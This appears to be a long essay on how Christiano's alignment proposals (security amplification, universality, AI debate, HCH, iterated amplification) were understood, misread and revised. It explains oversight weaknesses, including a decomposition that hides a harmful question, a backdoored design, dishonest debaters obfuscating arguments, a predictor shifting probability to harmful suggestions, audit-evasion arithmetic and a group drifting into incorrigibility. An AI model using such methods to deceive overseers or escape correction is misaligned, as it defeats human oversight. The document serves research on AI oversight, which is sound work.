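To judge whether simple questions were safe, he relied on a search for attacks. One person writing a question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, and ten produce 2 million. He guessed that people actively looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. At 50 times, a year of work by ten people would be equivalent to testing 100 million random questions. He felt "pretty safe" relying on $10^8$ questions (about 27 bits) to contain no attack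 on a careful person, pretty unsafe with numbers like $10^{30}$ (about 100 bits), and unsure where attacks would start to appear in between.

He wrote of the measure, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use". He thought a better definition would probably need a more careful account of how subquestions connect to their parent questions, and he invited others to work on it.

### Weak points in the argument

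The measure depends on the procedure it is supposed to assess, because half of $\mu$ comes from picking subquestions. It is still well defined. If $\nu$ is the distribution of questions he gets by his other methods, and $T$ is the step from a question to a random subquestion, then $\mu = \tfrac12 \nu + \tfrac12 T\mu$, which expands to $\tfrac12\nu + \tfrac14 T\nu + \tfrac18 T^2\nu$ and so on. This series has exactly one sum, so the definition avoids HCH's problem of having many solutions or none.

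The measure is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, though. A bad procedure could split every question into 16 parts, one of which is always the same harmful question, $X$. Then $\mu(X)$ would be at least 1/32, so $X$ would count as a very simple question, of five bits or less. The procedure would pass the test of producing simpler pieces and still harm the group at every step. Random testing would expose $X$ almost immediately, so the circular measure turns a problem for proof into a problem for testing. But any change to the procedure also changes $\mu$, so the testers have to start again.

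Random testing also gives less assurance about any single question than the 27-bit figure implies. A question with a probability of exactly $10^{-8}$ has a 37% chance of never appearing in $10^8$ draws. The search can show that attacks are rare as a group, but it could miss a few among the simple questions.

"Strictly simpler" is also a weak requirement. A chain of ever simpler questions has to end, because at most $2^k$ questions can have a complexity of $k$ bits or less, but it could be very long. If each split removed one bit, a question would need 73 levels to get from 100 bits down to 27. With 16 parts at each level, the full tree would have about $10^{88}$ questions at the bottom. Distillation is supposed to avoid having to answer them all, but about 73 successive models, one for each level, would each have to be free of new faults.

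The switch to complexity also changed what security meant. In 2016, it meant the effort an attacker needs to find a bad input, while in the later post it means how rarely Christiano's random questions would include one. The two definitions agree if the attacker searches by the same random methods. But a clever attacker may find an attack that those methods would almost never produce, and the proof then depends entirely on the group breaking that attack down.

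Christiano called the fifth requirement an important open question, and gave two ways corrigible members could form an incorrigible group. First, ideas that spread well through the group could come to dominate it and direct it toward other ends. Second, the group could go wrong through a series of reasonable steps. For example, one copy asks "What does the user want?" and gets a description of the user's values. Another asks which behaviour is best according to those values. The group is now acting on its own estimate of the user's values, and may have no reason to accept a correction if the estimate is wrong. Christiano thought more security and reliability amplification would probably handle the first problem, but he didn't have the theory needed for the second, which would explain which kinds of optimisation make a system incorrigible.

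A deeper difficulty is that safety favors a small $k_0$ while ability favors a large one. Some skills, such as translating a whole sentence, don't survive being split up, a point Christiano credited to Wei Dai. He proposed to split tasks anyway and accept the loss, which would leave an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions. The billionth most common question can't have a probability above $10^{-9}$, so its complexity is at least 30 bits, a little outside the range he trusted. Nobody knew whether copies of such an overseer could solve arbitrarily hard problems together. He called this property *universality*, and the proof is of little use without it.

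### Universality

Christiano returned to this question in *Towards formalizing universality*, which appeared by January 2019. He wanted to define what it means for a question-answering system, such as a team of people, to know at least as much as any simpler computation. He called this property "ascription universality", an awkward name he chose partly to mark the definition as preliminary.

The definition treats beliefs as expectations. Write $\mathbb{E}^1$ for the system's expectations, $\mathbb{E}^2$ for those of the computation it oversees, and $\mathbb{E}$ for those of whoever is judging between them. The system *dominates* the computation if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every "nice" piece of information $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,

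$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big].$$

Whatever the judge learns about the system's beliefs and the computation's beliefs, she still adopts the system's estimate. If she hears that the system expects a value of about 3 and the computation about 8, she expects about 3. A universal system has to dominate every set of beliefs that anyone could reasonably ascribe to the computation. No fixed system can do this for every possible computation, so Christiano let the system's resources grow with the complexity of the computation.

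He used this definition to explain what an overseer is for. Suppose an AI designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. If the overseer dominates the AI and the backdoor will work, the overseer knows about it. Since the overseer knows everything relevant that the AI knows, if the AI picks the action the overseer rates highest, the judge has no reason to expect another action to be better.

The definition remains vague. Christiano didn't define a "reasonable" way to ascribe beliefs, which he called the biggest source of informality, and he was unsure that the equation captured the right property. A commenter asked what happens if $X$ is a random number that only the judge has thought of. The equation fails because the judge knows $X$ and the system doesn't, so a universal system has to know everything the judge knows.

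The commenter suggested a weaker condition, that once the judge has heard the system's estimate of $X$, nothing else about the two sets of beliefs should change her mind. Christiano answered with a counterexample in which the system knows two numbers, 0 and 10, and the judge knows only that $X$ is the second of them. The system can't tell which number is meant, so it estimates 5. If the judge then learns that the system believes the second number is 10, she changes her expectation from 5 to 10. The new condition therefore also fails, and Christiano could show this in a few lines because there was an equation to test.

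It also exposed a problem for security amplification. A person limited to small, safe questions can't use everything that an ordinary person knows. A system made of such people is therefore not universal relative to an ordinary judge, even if it can reason about anything. Christiano saw this and considered using a judge with equally limited knowledge. But then someone has to decide whether that judge is good enough to rely on, and he noted the risk of begging the question. Universality wouldn't guarantee security either, since he expected that a team might misbehave on exotic inputs even if none of its members ever saw one.

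Adam Shimi, who later wrote an explainer of the idea, advised readers to treat universality as a search for the right definition and Christiano's equation as a partial answer. Shimi also argued that $\Phi$ should be "continuous" rather than "open", the topological term Christiano had used, so that $\Phi$ depends on only a finite number of the system's beliefs. The definition still lacked a rule for ascribing beliefs, because nobody had found one.

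Cryptographers have a precise concept with almost the same name. In *Security Amplification via Robust Indistinguishability Combiners*, Applebaum, Bitansky and Geier describe a security amplifier as a way to turn a weakly secure cryptographic construction into a strongly secure one. They say that there is a natural intuition about how to build one, but that formalising it has been challenging and general results remain limited. So progress can be slow even when a field agrees on what "secure" means.

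### Debate as a comparison

Debate had a mathematical statement from the start. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compared a judge and two debaters to the machines of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, all problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Christiano also proposed security amplification, so its lack of a similar statement isn't explained by his being an unclear writer.

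A debate helps the judge so much because it follows only one path through the tree of subquestions. One debater breaks a claim into parts, the other picks the part she thinks is false, and they repeat this until the judge can check what is left. A debate about a question 73 levels deep would need 73 rounds rather than $10^{88}$ answers.

The result was presented as an analogy, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which set up a separate formal model, called the analogy promising. The result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes showed that without this assumption, a dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that one part must be false but neither debater can tell which.

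A quick test can show that a large number, the product of two secret primes, isn't prime. A debater who insists that it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. Her opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which, and no one knows a fast way to do that. Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

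Theorists then knew which assumption to replace. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gave a protocol in which a debater with limited computing power can win by arguing for the right answer, but the debaters have to write out the full argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to debates that follow a single path and changed the opponent's job. The prover, Alice, breaks the claim into parts. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong.

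If one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, where his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01, and her reward shrinks with it.

The guarantee requires a *stable* argument, meaning that if each part is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some modest number $\rho$. In a debate $d$ levels deep, an honest Alice who can answer every part of a stable argument expects to earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. If Bob plays well, an Alice who is right on a fraction $p$ of questions averages at most $p/\rho^{d+1}$, plus a small error. Alice may lose with a true argument if it is unstable, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

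The original version of this theorem was wrong. It defined stability with conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected version of July 2026 uses the overall probability that each part is wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. They and Brown-Cohen then improved on the protocol itself. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob either object that an argument is too delicate or choose a part at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure.

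Their example is a claim that holds if most published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds do, and the claim is false. Then at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, a single false paper could remove the majority, so Bob rejects the argument as too delicate. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, he catches a false claim at least once in 1,024 debates on average, whereas checking the full tree, with 99 parts per level, would take more than nine billion questions. The number of repetitions grows as $\rho^d$, and Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that relies only on asking the human questions can do fundamentally better.

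Other theorists changed the setting. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how much of a debate the judge must read when both debaters have unlimited computing power. One debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other points to a single mistake. For a circuit with a million logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to find the disputed gate and three more to check it. Chen, Kalai and Xi, in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), replaced the two debaters with a single prover. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) takes a proof that some kinds of secrecy towards the judge are impossible and extends it to debate. It also lists how its definition differs from the 2023 definition, including that only the prover now sees the evidence for the answer.

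A precise statement helped even when it was unrealistic or wrong. Barnes could identify the assumption that failed. Chen, Li and Xun could repair a theorem, and others could change one condition and see what followed. Christiano's proof outline had some of the same advantages, since anyone can check its five-bit calculation. But he had already disowned the measure behind it, so refuting that measure would have told him nothing new.

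Debate also had more existing theory to draw on. Complexity theorists had been studying competing provers since at least 1981, so they could apply their existing tools as soon as someone described debate in their terms. Security amplification needed a theory of which questions are dangerous to a human mind, and no established field had one. With only one success and one failure to compare, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from precise writing and how much from debate being easier to make precise.

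### The judge as an oracle

The theorems about debate are precise because they leave out the problem that security amplification was meant to solve. They represent human judgement as an *oracle*, a function that takes a question and returns yes or no, and nothing in the model represents an attack. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the correct answer to a question at the bottom of the tree is defined as whatever the oracle returns, so if "not playing solitaire" made the judge answer wrongly, the wrong answer would count as correct.

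Stability comes closest to a defence, but it resembles reliability amplification more than security amplification. Stability limits the damage when each part of an argument has a small chance of being wrong. If one flaw in the judge corrupts every answer, $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the bound $\rho\varepsilon$ no longer rules anything out.

Li and colleagues conclude that to make further progress on debate protocols, theorists must stop assuming that they can only ask the human judge questions and observe the answers. The classical alternative would be to use the judge's inner workings, but they think it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgement. Lechner and colleagues allow for wrong verdicts, but their model doesn't describe which inputs cause them, which was the question Christiano started from in 2016.

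## What learners found hard

Between 2018 and 2020, several people trying to learn Christiano's ideas wrote down where they got stuck. Some were newcomers, and at least one was a professional researcher working on a closely related proposal. Their accounts are good evidence of what confused these people, but weaker evidence of why. Most of their questions are about what a name refers to, how two proposals are related, whether something is a method or only an ideal, or what some part of the scheme is for.

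### Names that changed meaning

Alex Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, warned that most people took "HCH" to mean weak HCH, the version in Christiano's original post, while Christiano by then always meant strong HCH. Zhu's own description of strong HCH also differed slightly from the usual one, letting workers read and write to a shared memory instead of using only dialogue and pointers. Readers could therefore meet four things called HCH: weak HCH, the usual strong HCH, Zhu's version of strong HCH, and the program called `HCH` in Christiano's code.

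Issa Rice, who kept a public wiki of notes on AI safety, had trouble with the word "agent". Rice couldn't see how a system could become superhuman and still approximate HCH, whose agents are only human-level. The confusion arose because people used "agent" both for one worker and for the whole tree of workers. Each worker in HCH stays at human level, but the tree can be far more capable.

In 2019 Wei Dai, who had been questioning Christiano about his approach since at least 2016, listed eleven confusions that seemed to be mostly resolved. Seven are about the meaning of a word or phrase. Christiano had begun to use "alignment" for the problem of making an AI try to do what its user wants, while others used it for a larger set of problems. "Act-based" first described an AI that does the sort of thing a person would do, and later an AI that serves a person's short-term preferences as they would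 be after long reflection. "Strategy stealing" means finding a strategy that works as well as someone else's, rather than copying theirs. Dai made the list partly because he kept falling back into confusions that Christiano had already cleared up.

Part of the trouble with names came from ideas that were still unfinished. A glossary can fix this sort of problem if the author has settled on a meaning, but Christiano often hadn't. In the comments under Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he agreed that his post on corrigibility "was unclear" and said that he still had no simple definition. He acknowledged that readers were trying to follow views that kept changing, and for that reason he was conflicted about how much of his early thinking to publish. He had settled on "a medium level of communication" because he thought the benefits were large.

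### Eight proposals and how they relate

In September 2019 Rice tried to put all the recursive approaches to alignment into one table. Rice wanted to find a small set of parameters, so that each approach would be the same template with different settings. The main respondent objected that Rice had treated every item as something people could build, when some were ideals, some were hypotheses and one was a component. The respondent sorted eight items by what it would take to build them and by whether the system does a task itself or produces a reward signal to train another system.

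| Item | What it would take to build | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Weak HCH | Infinite computing power, so it is only an ideal | Answers |
| Strong HCH | Infinite computing power, so it is only an ideal | Answers |
| Factored cognition | People, without machine learning | Answers |
| Factored evaluation | People, without machine learning | A reward signal |
| Iterated amplification | Machine learning | Answers |
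| Recursive reward modelling | Machine learning | A reward signal |
| Meta-execution | A component of other approaches | Depends on the approach |
| Debate | Not classified, as "not really a recursive method" | Not classified |

By this account, only iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are clearly approaches to alignment. The rest of the table shows what those two methods approximate or depend on. Factored cognition, for example, also refers to the hypothesis that strong HCH can solve any task, and debate is unlikely to work if that hypothesis is false.

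The reply also needed corrections. It originally said that in weak HCH each person consults one other, forming a chain, and that only strong HCH branches into a tree. Rice could see how a chain would compute a factorial, since 5! is 5 times 4!, and 4! is 4 times 3!. But a question such as "Should I get laser eye surgery?" seems to need several subquestions. Rice also noticed that Zhu's FAQ describes weak HCH as an infinite tree, and wrote that one of the two explanations must be wrong, "but I have no idea which".

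Zhu was right. Christiano's definition gives Hugh a machine to consult and doesn't limit how many questions he can ask, so weak HCH can branch. The respondent knew the material well enough to classify eight proposals but had misremembered the basic structure of one of them, and withdrew the claim about chains after rereading the FAQ and Christiano's post on strong HCH. The respondent also conceded that "component" was a poor description of meta-execution as a whole.

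Researchers at DeepMind had similar trouble relating their own work to Christiano's. In 2018 they published a research agenda based on reward modelling, in which an AI learns from human feedback what people want. In the recursive version, AI systems trained this way help people judge the results of harder tasks. When a forum user asked how this fitted with Christiano's agenda, one of the researchers answered, "I'm not entirely sure", and added that other people seemed to struggle with his agenda too. While developing their method, the team had thought of amplification as something quite different. The researcher now had the impression that it covered debate, factored cognition, reward modelling and even AlphaGo, and couldn't see what it left out.

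Christiano replied that iterated amplification was a very general framework, covering any training scheme that alternates amplification with distillation. Recursive reward modelling fits, although he understood that DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently. Debate doesn't fit, at least on its face, but he and Geoffrey Irving expected debate and amplification to either both work or both fail. He also said that the human wasn't essential, because the process might start from a simple core of corrigible reasoning instead. This would have surprised anyone who had learned the scheme from Ajeya Cotra's summary, where the same person leads the group in every round.

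His framework divided the problem of training an aligned AI into two problems that each looked easier. He had introduced it mostly as "an analysis tool rather than a flag planting exercise", and he wasn't trying to claim credit for every method that divided the problem this way. He admitted that it had probably been naive to expect people to separate the analysis from a claim of credit without much more care on his part.

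A broad category helped Christiano look for problems that many possible methods would share, but it was less useful to readers who wanted to know what he was proposing to build. DeepMind still developed a closely related method, so in this case the confusion probably just led to some duplicated thinking and a delay in comparing results.

### Pictures of HCH

Zhu wrote that the relationship between HCH and the systems that amplification produces was "very commonly misunderstood". He said that readers should imagine a corrigible AI assistant in each box of the tree rather than a person, and that no system produced during training ever thinks like an HCH. The distilled models are ordinary learned systems, and only the amplified group divides up its work in a similar way to HCH.

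This seems to conflict with the claim in the reply to Rice that training approaches HCH in the limit. The two can both be true if the limit concerns the system's answers and Zhu's point concerns how the system reaches them. In that case, a safety argument based on how people in the tree reason doesn't automatically apply to a model that has only learned to match their answers. Zhu was still confused about the sense in which an HCH would approve of the system's thinking.

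William Saunders worried about a different picture, in which HCH resembles Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A hired worker reads an ordinary question, thinks briefly, sends subquestions to other workers and combines their replies. The system may appear safe because the worker means well and everyone writes in plain language. Saunders thought this was an incomplete reason to trust it, because such a system could still hand control to an unsafe process as it grew.

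He offered two alternatives. In the first, a team of safety researchers led by Alice lists 100 million questions and writes subquestions for each, with simple code to combine the answers. The "human" in HCH is then only a lookup in this table. If each writer finished 100 entries per working day, the table would take about 4,000 person-years. So in the second, Alice's team writes a manual and trains Bob to follow it. In both cases, safety depends much more on the team's preparation than on Bob's good sense.

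Dai objected that these versions have downsides too. Some people liked Christiano's approach because it would learn to reason in ways that people endorse, so researchers wouldn't have to find and solve every problem of reasoning in advance. A lookup table brings that requirement back. Saunders partly agreed, but pointed out that a trained person can understand a question with a typo, while the table might fail. Saunders had tried to correct a misleading picture, but the discussion became a disagreement about where the safety was supposed to come from, which better wording alone wouldn't settle.

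Some readers misunderstood the proposal because they kept a picture of it that had been closer to correct earlier. In March 2016, Dai described the first agent as like a simulated person with one day to think, and Christiano didn't object. That October, Christiano proposed security amplification, which instead relied on workers who each see very little. Dai later realised that such workers would lack ordinary common sense and would have to think in very alien ways. He wished Christiano had warned readers in big letters to throw out their old intuitions.

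### Parts without a stated purpose

Liam Donovan knew the names of the parts of meta-execution but did not understand the purpose of one of them, the "level of indirection". Donovan suggested that HCH and annotated functional programming might mainly make the group more capable, while the indirection might mainly make it more secure.

Ought's account supports the second half of this guess, but the pointers that hide a dangerous message from the workers come from annotated functional programming, so the protection depends on both.

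Another reader was unsure why the scheme included amplification. In most summaries, amplification makes the system more capable and distillation reduces the computing power it needs. After a conversation with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, this reader came to think that amplification was also meant to save computing power, because a model can learn faster from an amplified group's answers than from one person's. Otherwise, developers could simply train a model to imitate people. The reader called this one of the most confusing things about the scheme and still wasn't sure they had understood it.

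### What the explainers added

Cotra's summary was popular. The LessWrong user habryka called it "very understandable and quite compelling" in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra* (2018). The DeepMind author said that it and the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues were the clearest accounts available, and Zhu recommended Cotra's summary as an introduction.

However, the short accounts that were easiest to read tended to leave out much of the safety argument. Zhu described a common misconception that the whole scheme consists of amplifying an aligned assistant, distilling the result by imitation, and repeating. That version explains how the system becomes more capable but omits much of what is supposed to keep it aligned. In Zhu's account, imitation mostly gets each new model started. Most of the safety comes from reinforcement learning, in which the amplified group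 rewards the new model for behaviour it approves of and questions it about its reasons. Yet the respondent in Rice's thread called the imitation version "the canonical example" and said it was the one explainers covered.

The central safety measure in Zhu's FAQ is a random audit. A thorough check of the new model's reasoning is expensive, so the group performs one only occasionally and punishes any subversion severely. Suppose the model gains $G$ from cheating when there is no audit and loses $L$ when there is one, and that audits happen with probability $q$. Cheating doesn't pay if

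$$qL > (1-q)G.$$

If audits happen 1% of the time, the penalty for cheating must be more than 99 times the gain. This assumes that every audit detects cheating, which requires the model to explain its thinking in a form the group can check. In *Stupid questions* on Issawiki, Rice listed confusion about whether the distilled model explains its own outputs and what the explanations would look like. No explainer could have fully answered that, because Zhu himself called generating comprehensible descriptions of arbitrary thinking a major open problem.

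Rice nevertheless wrote a stage-by-stage explanation, *My understanding of how IDA works*, on Issawiki. It starts differently from Cotra's. Hugh rates actions instead of showing the first model how to do the job, and the model learns what he approves of. Like existing machine-learning systems, this model is better than people at some things and worse at others. In the next stage, Hugh still rates actions, but copies of the first model help him, which is much like giving him more time to think.

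Zhu wrote the FAQ after being very confused, talking to others with similar confusions and checking his understanding with Christiano many times. Early drafts still contained serious errors that Christiano asked him to correct. Christiano had no major disagreements with the final version, which gave critics a statement of his views to argue with. One reader said the FAQ made them feel for the first time that they understood the whole agenda, and was a major reason they eventually came to work on it.

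A clear explanation can also make an unproven claim easy to follow. Zhu wanted to show that a person of fairly ordinary ability could solve very hard problems with enough time. He supposed that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ would make the work take 100 times as long. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need $2{,}000 \times 100^3$ years, or two billion. The example conveys the intuition well, but Zhu offered no evidence for the factor of 100. Some insights might be out of reach for that person, however long they worked.

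### Four weeks and eighteen comments

*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* came out of about four weeks that Chi Nguyen spent on the agenda during a research fellowship in the summer of 2019. Nguyen began with no background in machine learning, computer science or AI safety. The piece appeared a year later without the restructuring and corrections Nguyen had planned. Nguyen chose to be wrong rather than vague so that mistakes would be easy to find. Christiano reviewed the first third to half, and Nguyen inserted his comments word for word.

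Of the eighteen, ten mainly change the emphasis or add context, seven reject something Nguyen had written, and one concerns a claim that Christiano thought he might have made himself. A few could fit in more than one group.

In a typical change of emphasis, Christiano wanted readers to know that he was trying to solve only one part of the safety problem, and that even an aligned AI could contribute to a catastrophe. He also declined credit for the argument that alternating amplification and distillation can be very powerful, since others had already covered it.

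The claims Christiano rejected are more serious. Nguyen wrote that the scheme aims to prevent catastrophic mistakes, and Christiano replied that it aims only to prevent intentional catastrophic actions. Nguyen thought the cycle of amplification and distillation might take anything from seconds to millennia, but Christiano expected it to run alongside ordinary training and take exactly as long. Nguyen also presented the scheme as a safe version of self-play, in which a system learns by playing against itself. Christiano said it had no particular connection with self-play. The mistake may have come from the standard example in explanations of amplification, AlphaGo Zero, which does learn by self-play.

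The remaining comment is about whether a corrigible AI must also be aligned with what its user wants. Nguyen reported that Christiano thought so, citing a statement from April 2018. Christiano commented, "I don't really think this is true (though I may well have said it)". He had indeed written, in the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, that "corrigibility implies alignment but not the other way around". Nguyen had accurately reported an old view, so careful reading of the old posts couldn't have prevented this error.

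The moderator who selected the post for the forum's curated list found it more useful with its mistakes than it would have been without them, because the contrast between Nguyen's interpretation and Christiano's replies helped to locate the correct idea. But some confusion remained after the corrections. When a reader asked what an AI would look like if it were corrigible but not aligned, one reply instead described an AI that was aligned but not corrigible.

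Nguyen explained the purpose of security amplification with a short story about Kim, who almost never steals for fun but always does when a crush suggests it. When that happens, every copy of Kim would vote to steal. Nguyen was a newcomer and made the aim clear in a few lines, which suggests that Christiano's more technical presentation was harder than it had to be.

Nguyen named meta-execution as the current method proposed for security amplification, "which I will not explain in this document", and gave no reason. As a stand-in, Nguyen suggested a mechanism that cuts every input into strings of ten words, which would probably be too simple for an attacker to corrupt. But a ten-word string can easily contain "not playing solitaire", the dangerous phrase in Christiano's example, so the stand-in does not handle the case that meta-execution was meant to handle.

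### Readers who left no record

These accounts may understate how hard the posts were for an ordinary reader, because they all come from people who kept going. Nguyen had a fellowship and several weeks, and Zhu could ask Christiano questions directly. Someone who gave up on the HCH post after an hour and chose another research topic had little reason to write about it. The accounts could also exaggerate how often readers were confused, since people who understood a post at once had no need to ask about it.

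The learners' accounts also weren't independent of each other. Rice used Zhu's FAQ to check the reply about HCH, and Nguyen drew on both Zhu and Cotra. If several learners shared a confusion, they may have picked it up from the same explainer rather than from Christiano.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it has no comparison group. Dai told Christiano that, among the people he had debated at length online, Christiano's writings on alignment tended to be "the hardest to understand and easiest to misunderstand". That compares Christiano with other writers, but it is one reader's impression and doesn't separate the writing from the difficulty of the subject. Controlled studies of jargon separate the two by giving different groups different versions of the same text. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many more people would have understood HCH from a better post, or whether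 the reader who credited Zhu's FAQ would have joined the work without it.

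## What critics misread and what they changed

While learners mostly asked Christiano what he meant, his critics had to interpret his proposal and argue against it in public, where he could answer them. Some of their objections rested on misreadings, and his explanations resolved them. Others exposed gaps in the proposal or disagreements that remained after he explained it.

### Yudkowsky's free variables

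Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was looking for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. In March 2018 he summarised his doubts about amplification in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which he later published with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. It starts with a complaint about "free variables", the details that the proposal left open. Christiano could usually answer an objection, but each answer seemed to make some other difficulty worse, and Yudkowsky couldn't find a set of choices that made the whole scheme work. He also warned readers that he might be attacking his own "potentially straw misunderstanding" of the proposal.

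One open choice was how long each simulated worker should think. Yudkowsky believed that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Paul Christiano could do good things. But the training examples come from real people, and nobody could collect enough examples if each took a month, so the workers got one day. Yudkowsky doubted that workers who start afresh every day could ever understand anything deep.

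Another choice was how exact the imitation should be. A perfect copy of a good person is as trustworthy as the person. But a system that can learn to make one would already be superintelligent, and someone would have to make that system safe first. A cruder copy is easier to build, but it may not keep the person's good qualities.

Christiano called these legitimate difficulties and largely agreed with the account of them, "though not his account of my current beliefs". He also specified that the imitation would be inexact, and he thought that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers. Safety then depended on two unsolved problems. One was *informed oversight*, in which a smarter system recognises harmful side effects in what a weaker one does. The other was reliability, which meant preventing rare but catastrophic failures. He wrote that if someone convinced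 him either problem was impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

The free-variables complaint therefore found a real gap. A clearer post would have shown readers the gap sooner, but only research could fill it.

### Beliefs that Christiano didn't hold

Yudkowsky also spent effort on positions that Christiano didn't hold. He was most interested in exact imitation, because it would avoid what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test whether a program solves the cube, but it is much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. A reward for solving cubes doesn't rule out this hidden behavior, whereas an exact imitation of a person would have only that person's properties.

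Christiano agreed with the reasoning, but he thought exact imitation, the feature that most attracted Yudkowsky, was implausible and didn't intend to rely on it. He also shared several of Yudkowsky's objections.

Another misreading began in a conversation in which Yudkowsky asked how anyone could possibly train a trustworthy imitator, and Christiano listed three techniques. One was to train a large, varied collection of predictors, so that at least one would be honest, and to throw out those that predicted badly. Yudkowsky mistook this technique for the whole scheme and estimated the resources it would need with a million predictors.

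He supposed that a dishonest predictor could make room for its harmful suggestions by taking one millionth of the probability away from the honest answers. Each comparison with a real person would then count against it only slightly. After $n$ comparisons, its odds would have fallen by a factor of

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^n \approx e^{-n/10^6}.$$

It takes about seven million comparisons to reduce the odds a thousandfold. Some predictors might also have gained a thousandfold advantage through lucky bets, so Yudkowsky doubled the figure to 14 million. Each comparison requires a day of human thought, so the total is about 38,000 years.

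Christiano replied that he had mentioned the collection of predictors as a possible approach, not a necessary one. He guessed that a small, fixed number of comparisons per bad predictor would be enough, but he had become pessimistic about the technique for other reasons. Yudkowsky had allowed that it might be only an illustration, but he had still done a careful calculation about something Christiano no longer favoured. Because the suggestion came from a private conversation, other readers couldn't have warned him.

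Summaries could cause misreadings too. Christiano had written that he aimed to combine agents without creating pressure towards bad behaviour. Rohin Shah's newsletter presented this goal as a fact, stating that there "is no optimization pressure to be unaligned". A commenter then accused Christiano of wilful blindness, and Christiano asked where he had made such a strong claim.

### Can good workers run a bad machine?

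Yudkowsky's central objection still stood after all the corrections. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and are then replaced. He asked whether enough of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. He chose this example because no everyday comparison explains the method well enough for an engineer to use it.

If no worker ever understands the method, they may just be running a program. Yudkowsky compared this to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written rules. That person couldn't use the replies to order a favourite dish, and the workers' good intentions likewise wouldn't affect what the program did.

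Christiano answered that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. He wanted to begin with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation and then combine them without introducing any. He agreed that well-meaning workers can carry out a harmful process. The remaining disagreement was about whether difficult thinking can be divided up, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

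In the comments, a reader made this disagreement more precise. The reader had written about splitting up the task of emulating a brilliant scientist's year of reasoning. Christiano pointed out that the group splits up the scientist's problem, not the year of thought. The reader corrected the sentence but still had doubts, so the two of them compared specific group sizes and working times. The reader thought 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could probably match one scientist's year. But the reader thought ten million scientists with ten minutes each couldn't match one scientist's week, despite having nearly 10,000 times as long in total, because ten minutes wouldn't be enough to absorb what the others had already worked out.

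This disagreement over how much time a worker needs has lasted, but it is much more useful than the original question about aligned parts because people can test it. Christiano also predicted that within about one to two years there would be good demonstrations that people could split up such tasks. When a reader asked two years later, he said progress was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped, and invited the reader to check again in a year.

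### Wei Dai's translator

Wei Dai found a gap in Christiano's proposal that led Christiano to change it. Dai imagined an expert translator and asked how copies of this person, each limited to a small piece of text, could translate as well as a machine trained on pairs of sentences. The expert learned the skill from many examples, can't inspect it, and can use it only by reading a whole sentence.

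Dai could think of only one way for the group to match the machine. Each copy would do the arithmetic for a tiny part of the machine's neural network, like a "human transistor". The group would then produce good translations without using anything the expert knows about language.

Christiano suggested ways to divide some of the work of translation. One copy could ask whether a phrase is an idiom, and another could ask which grammatical rule produced it and how its meaning depends on its parts. These questions draw only on the part of a translator's knowledge that the translator can put into words.

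An abstract version of the problem shows why more copies don't help. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function that assigns yes or no to every string of bits, and the person can take in one bit per second. If each copy works for at most $N$ seconds, none can take in a string of $N + 1$ bits. Since the function is random, its values for shorter strings don't help predict its value for the longer one, so the group can never work out the answer.

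Christiano accepted the argument and settled for his "impoverished overseer", even though translations would get worse. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. It would then have to relearn French from books, data and human experts. Amplification no longer had to preserve every human skill, but it still had to preserve the ability to learn.

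Unclear writing didn't hinder this exchange. Dai had understood the proposal correctly, and his example was concrete enough for Christiano to see exactly what it ruled out.

### Two meanings of "corrigible"

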